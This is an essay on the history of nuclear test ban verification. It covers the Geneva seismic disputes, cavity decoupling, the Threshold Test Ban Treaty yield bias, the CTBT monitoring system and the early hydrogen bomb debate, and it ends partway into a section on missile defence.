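The last American test series before the pause, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. Two of them, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (19 kilotons), provided most of the useful new data. After studying the recordings, American seismologists decided that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal, because the nearby stations that recorded it had given unusually high readings. They lowered its magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the size of a seismic event, from 4.25 to 4.06. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so the lower estimate meant that many more earthquakes would resemble a bomb of a given size. The seismologists also decided that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the background noise, instead of twice, before anyone could rely on it.

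On 5 January 1959, American negotiators told Tsarapkin that the number of unidentified earthquakes would be at least ten times the 1958 estimate. The threshold above which the network could identify 90% of events would therefore be about 20 kilotons instead of 5. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, later told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

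This large conclusion rested on a small correction to Rainier's magnitude of 0.19, less than half the stated margin of error of 0.4. When scientists first briefed the Western negotiators in late November 1958, they thought the new results were within experimental error. Some members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, which approved the revision, later felt they had acted too hastily. But Eisenhower's government could hardly have hidden the data, since Congress would have refused to ratify a treaty if it had found out.

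A second American panel, under Lloyd Berkner, looked for ways to restore the network's performance. It reported in March 1959 that the planned network would leave unidentified about 1,500 earthquakes a year equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Better equipment, including 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10, would cut this to 300. The panel also recommended a large research programme, which the government funded. The same evidence could therefore support either abandoning a comprehensive ban or spending money to make one easier to monitor.

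Teller also threatened the consensus. He wanted to discredit the Geneva network, and had asked scientists at his weapons laboratory and at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the military, to find ways of evading it. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would push on the surrounding rock without permanently deforming it, which could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. At that factor, a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. Bethe, one of the ban's leading supporters, had told the Conference of Experts that cavities would not work, but he accepted Latter's argument when he heard it in January 1959.

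It was unclear whether anyone could build such a cavity. To muffle a 10-kiloton explosion by the full factor, engineers would have to dig a spherical hole 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground, and keep the work secret. The Berkner panel's public report mentioned only a reduction "of ten or more", and officials kept Latter's calculations from the public until December 1959. Until then, critics whose main worry was cavities had to argue in public about Hardtack II, and supporters of a ban had no chance to answer the critics' real objection.

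### Two lines through the same data

The Soviet Union treated the 1958 report as binding and refused for months to discuss the new data. It relented in November 1959, when Technical Working Group 2 met in Geneva with Fisk and Fedorov again leading their delegations. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Barth, uses the verbatim records to reconstruct what happened.

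The most consequential argument was about how strong a signal a bomb of a given size produces. The American scientists related the signal's magnitude *M* to the bomb's yield *Y* in kilotons by the formula *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, while the Soviet scientists used *M* = 4.2 + (2/3) log *Y*. The logarithms are base 10, so log *Y* is 0 for 1 kiloton and 1 for 10 kilotons.

| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude | Difference |
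|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 0.32 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 0.12 |

The two sides' estimates were close for large explosions and furthest apart for small ones. The American delegation estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would produce signals at least as strong as those from a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation first estimated 7,400 and later 3,000. The Conference of Experts had put the number at 10,000, so each side had moved away from the agreed figure in the direction that suited its government.

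The formulas explain only part of the gap. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a difference of 0.55 should mean about 3.5 times as many, which is close to the ratio of 25,000 to 7,400. The further Soviet cut to 3,000 must have had another source.

The formulas differed because the delegations chose different data. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from stations roughly 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, in a "shadow zone" where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens seismic waves. He also rejected two Californian stations with unusually low readings, and his delegation excluded the smaller explosions when it fitted its line. For Blanca, this selection raised the average magnitude from 4.8 to 5.1. Romney replied that the Americans used all the data, and the statistician John Tukey said that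 other statisticians would find the Soviet procedure very peculiar. Both sides had a point, because readings from the shadow zone do lower the average, and discarding inconvenient readings after seeing them can produce almost any result.

The delegations also disagreed about instruments and about Latter's theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. The Soviet scientists argued that the American seismographs did not meet the 1958 specifications, and Fisk answered that no existing instrument did. One Soviet scientist suggested that a large cavity might strengthen the signal. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet delegation conceded after several meetings that the idea was valid in theory, but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. The group could not agree on a joint assessment and attached separate American, British and Soviet statements to its report.

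Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but this does not prove that the scientists were taking orders. The American instructions did not tell the delegates to stress disagreement, and Barth found nothing in the records to show that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. Bethe, who wanted a ban, and Latter, who opposed one, defended the cavity theory side by side, so American views on the science did not simply follow views on the treaty. Governments still shaped the meeting. Jacobson and Stein report that the Soviet delegation could not sign anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958. They also argue that Washington pressed for the meeting partly because a technical conference let it put off deciding how much risk it would accept.

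### The argument over inspections

Three months after the scientists' talks ended, the diplomats were closer to a treaty than before. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the air and the sea, and underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, on condition that both sides also stopped smaller underground tests while they did joint research. The threshold left out of the treaty's ban the smaller tests, whose weak signals the scientists disagreed about most.

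The number of inspections was harder to settle. The United States proposed that inspectors visit about 30% of unidentified events, which it expected to mean 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators insisted that the number was a political choice, and by 1961 they were offering three. In late August 1961 the American negotiator offered to drop the threshold in exchange for more control posts or more inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union openly ended the informal pause by announcing that it would resume testing. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that it would openly abandon a ban before it risked being caught in a violation.

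When negotiations resumed in March 1962, the two sides had swapped arguments. Western diplomats cited the 1958 report as proof that a treaty needed international controls, after three years of saying that new data had made it outdated. Soviet diplomats, who had treated the report as settled, said that science had advanced and that each country could now detect tests from its own territory. The American position was also inconsistent from one day to the next. The chief negotiator said that detection of small underground events had not greatly improved, and the Secretary of State then cited increased scientific knowledge as the reason for dropping the threshold.

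Eight countries that belonged to neither alliance tried to break the deadlock by proposing an international commission of scientists to study suspicious events and report on them. An earlier draft had stated more clearly that governments must admit the commission's inspectors, but the Indian delegate had the wording made vaguer, and the final text said that governments "could invite" them. Both sides agreed to negotiate on the basis of the plan, and each then claimed that the plan supported its own position on inspections. A neutral scientific body could not help while the governments disagreed about its powers.

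Better data soon made the American demand look excessive. In 1962 seismologists cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to about 40. Only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unidentified. In August the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, a comprehensive ban with fewer inspections than before and a partial ban that had no inspections and allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected both.

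After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the positions moved closer. President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. The United States later lowered its request to about seven, but the Soviet Union did not offer more than three. The two governments also discussed placing sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, which a group of American and Soviet scientists had suggested. Richards and Zavales report that those talks stopped with the Americans willing to accept seven stations and the Soviets willing to allow three.

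In July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban, for the first time without also asking for a pause in underground tests. American negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a comprehensive treaty. They asked for Frank Press, the only seismologist on their team, to meet his Soviet counterparts, but were told that all of them were away or unavailable. Within days the negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which closely followed the Western draft from 1962. It provided for no control posts or inspections, because each country would rely on its national technical means to monitor compliance.

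### Why underground tests stayed legal

Scientific uncertainty explains much of the delay between 1959 and 1961, when the United States could not be sure what the Geneva network would miss. It explains less of what happened afterwards. In 1960 the American standard was to inspect 30% of unidentified events. Applied to the 10 to 15 such events that the negotiators expected in 1962, it would have meant three to five inspections, which is close to what Khrushchev offered. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had by then dropped the threshold and also wanted to check smaller events, which are more common. But no technical calculation could show that seven inspections would deter cheating and three would not.

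While the two governments argued about the number of inspections, experts were also coming to doubt that an inspection would prove anything. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had exploded needed more than two months to find radioactive material. Swedish scientists at the 1962 talks doubted that inspectors would find any after a secret test, and American scientists increasingly agreed.

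Soviet diplomats said they resisted inspections because of espionage, and Soviet behaviour fits that explanation. Scoville noticed the same sensitivity in 1958, when Soviet scientists objected to aircraft and radio equipment that might collect intelligence. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its earlier consent to foreign staff at control posts. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued that Soviet leaders were relying on the secrecy of their missile sites to make up for having fewer missiles, a problem that Coe and Vaynman later described in general terms. Many strategists disagreed with Blackett, and observation satellites were making such secrecy harder to keep. Fear of spies also does not explain why the Soviet Union would accept three visits a year but not seven. Jacobson and Stein doubted that it would ever have accepted real inspections, but they pointed out that the United States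 never offered enough to test this.

Domestic opposition made it hard for Kennedy to offer the Soviets generous terms. He needed two-thirds of the Senate, and by the spring of 1963 a comprehensive ban probably lacked the votes even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Teller told Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to a pause with no policing. Some officials who opposed any ban had demanded an enormous international control organisation instead of attacking the ban directly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the partial treaty conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests, which a comprehensive ban would have ended however well it could be monitored. The Senate approved the partial treaty by 80 votes to 19.

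The Cuban missile crisis helps to explain why the two governments signed a treaty in 1963, but not why they left out underground tests. Western governments had proposed a draft of a partial ban two months before the crisis, and the argument over inspections continued after it. A partial ban had also become more attractive because fallout had risen sharply after the tests of 1961 and 1962, both countries had learned most of what they wanted from large explosions, and both were worried about China's nuclear programme.

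The scope of the treaty roughly followed the experts' agreement. It banned tests in the air, which had never caused serious disagreement among them, but allowed the underground tests they had argued about. Outer space was an exception. An American panel had warned in 1962 that tests there would be hard to detect, but neither government much wanted to conduct them, and the two sides agreed to ban them anyway.

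### How wrong the estimates were

The pessimistic estimates of 1959 were badly wrong. Romney had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, Richards and Zavales report, seismologists knew the true number was about zero. Several errors had inflated the estimate. Romney had assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more, while the later figure was about 7,500. He had also thought that a network like Penney's could reliably detect events only down to a magnitude of 4 to 4.5, when even a sparser one can detect events down to 3 to 3.5.

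Both of the rival 1959 formulas were inaccurate. A formula that seismologists published in 1981 for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 3.92 at 1 kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the American 3.65 and the Soviet 4.2. At the main Soviet test site, where the rock and the Earth's structure are different, the magnitude is about 4.45. The comparison is rough because magnitude scales have changed, but it suggests that even the Soviet delegation underestimated the strength of the signal from a Soviet test. Nobody at Geneva could have known this, because the Soviet Union did not carry out its first underground nuclear test until 1961.

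The optimists of 1958 had been right partly by luck. Their main method, first motion, proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the start of the signal. Monitoring worked in the end because seismologists discovered that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose deeper waves are the same size. They were publishing this result in 1963, too late to affect the treaty. Secret cavities also proved harder to use than Latter's critics or supporters could show in 1959. An American project to build one for a 100-ton explosion had spent more than its $3.2 million budget by 1965 without starting on the cavity.

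By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, although governments had not built the network that the experts had recommended. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have detected events about ten times weaker than the United States required in 1963. Much of the evidence that a comprehensive ban would be easy to monitor came from underground tests, most of which the ban would have prevented. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

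## Test ban verification after 1963

Richards and Zavales report that by 1983 the American seismologist Lynn Sykes and two colleagues had shown that 90% of seismic events of magnitude 4.5 or more were too deep or too far out at sea to be bombs, and that seismologists could identify the rest from their surface waves. American stations could easily detect large Soviet explosions, but by then officials and scientists in Washington were arguing about how large those explosions were.

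### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The choice of limit had little to do with seismology. According to Van Der Vink and Paine, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Defense Secretary insisted overnight on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, and the highest one interfered least with American weapons work. The limit did not take effect until 1976, and both countries could test larger warheads until then.

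To check compliance, analysts had to convert an explosion's seismic magnitude into a yield. The American formula came from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is colder and transmits the waves better, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. Seismologists call the difference between the sites the bias.

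Two formulas that seismologists published later show how much it matters. For a yield of *Y* kilotons, the magnitude *m* is:

- in Nevada, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- in Kazakhstan, *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

The base-10 logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would solve 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* and get about 470 kilotons, more than three times the legal limit. The last column of the table shows the result of first subtracting 0.2, half the bias at 150 kilotons, from the magnitude.

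| True yield in Kazakhstan | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield after half the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 38 kilotons | 22 kilotons |
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | 170 kilotons | 96 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 470 kilotons | 265 kilotons |

These figures depend on how seismologists fit the lines. Another pair of formulas, which the National Academies quote from a Russian seismologist, converts 150 kilotons to about 420.

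American scientists had early hints of the bias. In March 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and told the United States that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton bomb under Nevada conditions. Albert Latter, who had devised the cavity theory, refused to believe it without more details. Richards and Zavales think the Soviet comparison was about right. In 1965 the United States exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300. The bias would have made the magnitude limit proposed in 1960 very unequal, because 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

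### Half a correction

As soon as the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government denied any violation. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed correcting because it overestimated Soviet tests. But the panel recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a test. The smaller correction made the United States less likely to miss a violation but more likely to make a false accusation. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

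Seismologists outside the government increasingly rejected the charge that Soviet tests had exceeded the legal limit. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, Sykes and Ines Cifuentes calculated that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, while the accusers put them at between 260 and 800 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology. One would expect yields to cluster just under the limit if the Soviet government was obeying it and testing up to it.

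Expert panels working for the Air Force and for the Pentagon's research agency also recommended changing the method. The CIA did so in January 1986, which lowered its estimates by about 20%, according to *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (Gordon, 1986). An estimate of 190 kilotons would have fallen to about 150. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed the change and argued that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. His objection also weakened the accusation, which rested mainly on seismic readings.

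The treaty provided a way to correct the bias. Once both countries had ratified it, they would tell each other the yields of two past tests in each geologically distinct testing area, and seismologists could use these to calibrate their formulas. But senators were reluctant to ratify it, partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Carter left the treaty alone because he preferred to negotiate a complete ban, and the Reagan administration did so because it did not want ratification to lead to one. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

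### The same uncertainty, judged twice

Even with the right correction, measurements vary at random. In the 1970s the US government rated its method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that about 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations found this adequate. They reasoned that they would notice a series of illegal tests, and that any they missed would not give the Soviet Union much military advantage. The Reagan administration found the same factor of two unacceptable, although seismologists could do better by then.

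Its officials gave a military reason for being stricter. They told Congress that most Soviet missile warheads now had yields of around 500 kilotons, much smaller than in 1974, so an illegal test of 300 to 450 kilotons would be more useful than before. They also misdescribed the uncertainty. A Pentagon witness said that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have a true yield as high as 300. Van Der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton explosion has about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring more than 600. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both appear legal is about one in 1,600.

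Random error also makes a compliant country appear to be in violation. If it tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will measure above the limit. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests measured above the limit, and analysts who applied the same methods to American tests found roughly as many apparent violations.

Seismologists could reduce the random error by combining different types of wave. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to within a factor *K*, their average is accurate to within *K* raised to the power 1/√*Z*. When *K* is 2, averaging two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and averaging three reduces it to 1.5. Averaging does not reduce the bias, because all the measurements may share it. The government did not formally adopt the combined method and continued to tell policymakers that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

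In 1985 a panel of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, found that existing technology was not precise enough to determine compliance "in a legalistic manner", and wanted the President to be told. It also found that knowing Soviet yields precisely was not critical to national security, because a small gain in a missile's accuracy is worth a large increase in its warhead's yield. The panel came close to separating two questions that the public debate treated as one, whether compliance could be determined precisely and whether that precision mattered for national security. Two senators could accept both findings and still vote differently if one wanted to enforce the treaty's exact terms and the other cared only about military danger.

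### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The simplest way to learn how seismic waves travel from the Soviet test site was to put instruments near it. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the site in Kazakhstan and three around the Nevada site. American university researchers had the first station running by 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. The council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the project as an effort to show that verification was no obstacle to a ban. The council expected its permanent instruments, in holes 300 feet deep, to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site.

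The Soviet Union, which had refused to accept more than three automatic stations in 1963, let a private foreign group install three in the summer of 1986. The concession was easier to make because the Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985, so there were no Soviet explosions for the Americans to record. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported in July that the Soviet government had not yet decided whether to let the stations monitor its tests if they resumed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the United States had declined to join the pause.

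The Reagan administration would give the visiting Soviet seismologists access to the proposed Nevada sites only if they watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device the administration preferred. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 government-run stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, while its officials criticised seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory.

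The project did affect Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds for a year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The group says several moderate members saw the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. Amramina and Pilipenko, writing in Russia in 2018, credit the project with helping to restart the official talks. The timing is consistent with this, but Mikhail Gorbachev had already come to power wanting agreements with the United States, and the project might not have been possible without him.

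### The joint measurements of 1988

The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable is crushed indicates the yield. Officials said, based on four experiments in Nevada, that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. But at a depth of 700 metres, misjudging the distance from the bomb to the crushed end of the cable by one metre could change the result by 50 kilotons. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as good as CORRTEX.

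CORRTEX works only when the testing country invites inspectors to a known hole in advance, so it cannot catch secret tests. Frank Gaffney, who had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete ban regarded the device's limitations "as virtues", because time spent on it would postpone demands for a ban. Van Der Vink and Paine, who quote him, had a side in this dispute, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council. Gaffney did not share their politics, which makes his account more convincing.

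In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and proposed comparing their measurement methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would set off one bomb at its own site while scientists from both measured it. At the Nevada test in August 1988, the CORRTEX device reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. American officials replied that the test was clearly within the limit, though they had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt. They may well have been right about the American test, because the excess was smaller than the device's margin of error.

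In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used only seismic waves to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet test that September, very close to the on-site measurements. The joint experiment therefore confirmed what most seismologists already believed about past Soviet tests.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiment with bringing about ratification two years later. The new protocol allowed both on-site and seismic measurement of large tests. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and ratification followed on 11 December. The experiment probably mattered most because it met a condition the American government had set for itself. The Cold War was also ending, and approval no longer seemed likely to lead quickly to a complete ban, because the Bush administration had said it would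 first need an undefined period of experience with the new rules. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, seven weeks before ratification.

### A worldwide monitoring system

While the superpowers argued about yields, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976, on a Swedish proposal. Scientists from both alliances and from neutral countries designed a seismic network for a complete test ban and worked out how countries could exchange the data. Their mandate excluded the question of whether the system would be adequate to verify a ban, which the Conference of Experts had tried to answer in 1958.

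The narrower task probably helped the group survive the worst years of the 1980s, when its members' governments could not have agreed on what verification was adequate. The group ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, so when formal negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, the diplomats could start from a design that scientists had already tested. A third trial, begun in 1995, became the prototype for the treaty's monitoring system.

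The resulting International Monitoring System has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data on request. Other stations detect sound waves in the air and sea or collect radioactive particles and gases. Richards and Zavales report that the primary network can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the two formulas still hold at such small sizes, that magnitude corresponds to an unmuffled explosion of about 25 tons of TNT in Kazakhstan or 150 tons in Nevada. The experts of 1958 had hoped to identify most explosions of 5,000 tons.

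The treaty also settled the old dispute over who could order an on-site inspection. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must vote for one, so a suspicious event does not trigger an inspection automatically and no single country can veto it. On 24 September 1996, 71 states signed the treaty, including the five acknowledged nuclear powers, according to the National Security Archive. However, it cannot enter into force until all 44 listed countries that had nuclear reactors ratify it.

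### The Senate vote of 1999

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification required 67 votes in favour. Opponents argued that the United States might one day have to test to check that its ageing weapons still worked, and the directors of the weapons laboratories would not promise that computer simulations and laboratory experiments could replace testing indefinitely. Opponents also said that other countries could cheat with very small explosions. Ten days before the vote, the CIA had concluded that it could not monitor low-level Russian tests accurately enough to ensure compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Data From Russian Tests Unclear to CIA*. Sensors had detected two recent Russian tests in the Arctic but had not established what they were. Russian officials said they had used conventional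 explosives.

Party politics made defeat more likely. Republican leaders who opposed the treaty scheduled the vote with less than two weeks' notice, after two years without hearings on ratification. Sixty-two senators asked for a postponement, which suggests that some who voted against the treaty would have preferred not to decide on it then.

A complete ban is also harder to verify than a limit of 150 kilotons, because even with better seismology any network will miss explosions below some size, and the United States understands the treaty to forbid any nuclear yield. A senator who demanded proof of perfect compliance could therefore reject every possible monitoring system. Supporters had to argue, on military and strategic grounds, that the explosions a network would miss were too small to matter.

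In 2002, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found that monitors could detect and identify underground explosions down to about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. It found that a country testing in a cavity could hide an explosion of at most one or two kilotons. It also judged that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, and that tests small enough to hide would add little to the threat from Russia or China. A second committee reached similar conclusions in 2012 and found that monitoring had improved.

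Neither report led to another vote. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* records, but his administration gave priority to a treaty with Russia on long-range weapons, which the Senate approved in December 2010. When the second report appeared, Democrats and their allies held 53 seats and would have needed at least 14 Republican votes to approve the test ban. The committees had answered the technical objections of 1999 about as well as anyone could, but senators could still refuse to accept a small risk of undetected cheating or to give up the option of testing permanently.

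### Disputes over very small tests

Since 1999 most American accusations have concerned explosions near or below the limit of detection. *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* (Dodge, 2019) reports one such charge, by the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and notes that the treaty does not define a nuclear test explosion. The agency soon dropped the word "likely" and said that Russia had carried out tests with a nuclear yield (ExchangeMonitor, *Defense Intelligence Agency Says Russia Did Nuclear Yield Test*, 2019). It did not publish evidence that outside seismologists could check the way Sykes and others had checked the claims about the 150-kiloton limit.

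Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but in November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification, a move he presented as matching the position of the United States. Russia remains a signatory and said it would keep operating its monitoring stations. Its withdrawal raised the number of listed countries that have not ratified to nine. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

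In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, which he accused of testing secretly. His energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using cavities to muffle its explosions. China denied it. Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that runs the monitoring system, said the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. He later added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, too weak to determine their cause from those data alone. The treaty provides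 for on-site inspections in such cases, but no country can request one until the treaty enters into force.

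## The hydrogen bomb, missile defence and weapon locks

In the test ban talks, experts had to judge whether outsiders could detect a forbidden explosion. Governments also asked experts to judge the devices themselves, and the effect on the rivalry depended partly on who would benefit from each device. A hydrogen bomb would give its owner an advantage until the other side built one, and a missile shield would protect one side but worry the other. A lock that stops an officer or a thief from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation also makes the rival safer.

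### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Edward Teller and other scientists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", which would get much of its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to start an all-out programme. The committee met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

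Some of the advisers' reasons were technical. An ordinary atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a scarcer form that reactors would have to produce. The advisers thought calculations and laboratory experiments could not show whether a design would work, so someone would have to build the bomb and explode it. They still gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years.

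Their other reasons were moral and political. The Super would devastate hundreds of square miles, and its designers could make it as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium. Six members said that the United States should never build it, and that until world opinion changed, humanity would be much better off if nobody proved that such a weapon could work. They feared that every other government would learn from a successful test that the effort was worthwhile.

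The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred a conditional offer, in which the President would call the weapon wrong and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that existing instruments would probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting its debris. The committee's technical findings also supported their argument, because a country that needed tests to perfect the weapon could not do so in secret.

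The commissioners disagreed, and told President Truman in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally resolve the question within the Commission. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead without expert consensus that the bomb was feasible, because the Soviet Union might succeed in building one. Seven months later, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still described it as impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was "feasible or economically sensible".

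### The design of 1951

Calculations in 1950 showed that Teller's original design would need far more tritium than he had thought and would probably fail anyway. Early in 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignites. Oppenheimer and most of the other critics then stopped opposing the programme. At the 1954 hearing after which he lost his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, but the new one was "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it.

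This is odd if the main objection was moral, because a design that works makes a weapon of mass slaughter more dangerous. Oppenheimer's questioner noticed this. In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement he signed in 1949 had opposed the programme itself and not only a crash programme, though he said the advisers had told the Commission their opposition was not permanent. A plausible explanation is that technical doubt had made restraint seem to sacrifice little. Once American scientists could see how to build the bomb, they had to assume that Soviet scientists would work it out too.

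Fermi and Rabi's point about detection still applied to the new design, which also needed a full-scale test. In 1952 a State Department panel suggested postponing the first test and seeking an agreement that neither side would conduct one. Its members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science. The government went ahead with the test on 1 November, and the explosion was nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, and one with a compressed second stage in November 1955.

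Herbert York, a former director of a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could safely have followed its advisers' advice, because its large stock of atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet breakthrough. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. Both men may be right, in which case waiting would have been safe but would not have stopped the Soviet programme. The American government never raised the question with Moscow, and Soviet scientists took no part in the advisers' discussion, so Truman had no evidence that a rival's experts shared their doubts.

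### Why a missile defence is easy to beat

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing systems to shoot down each other's missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes the task. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warhead then coasts through space (for 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the United States) and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The coasting phase gives a defender the most time, but there is no air in space to slow light decoy balloons, so they travel alongside the heavy warhead. The defender must either tell them apart or shoot at everything.

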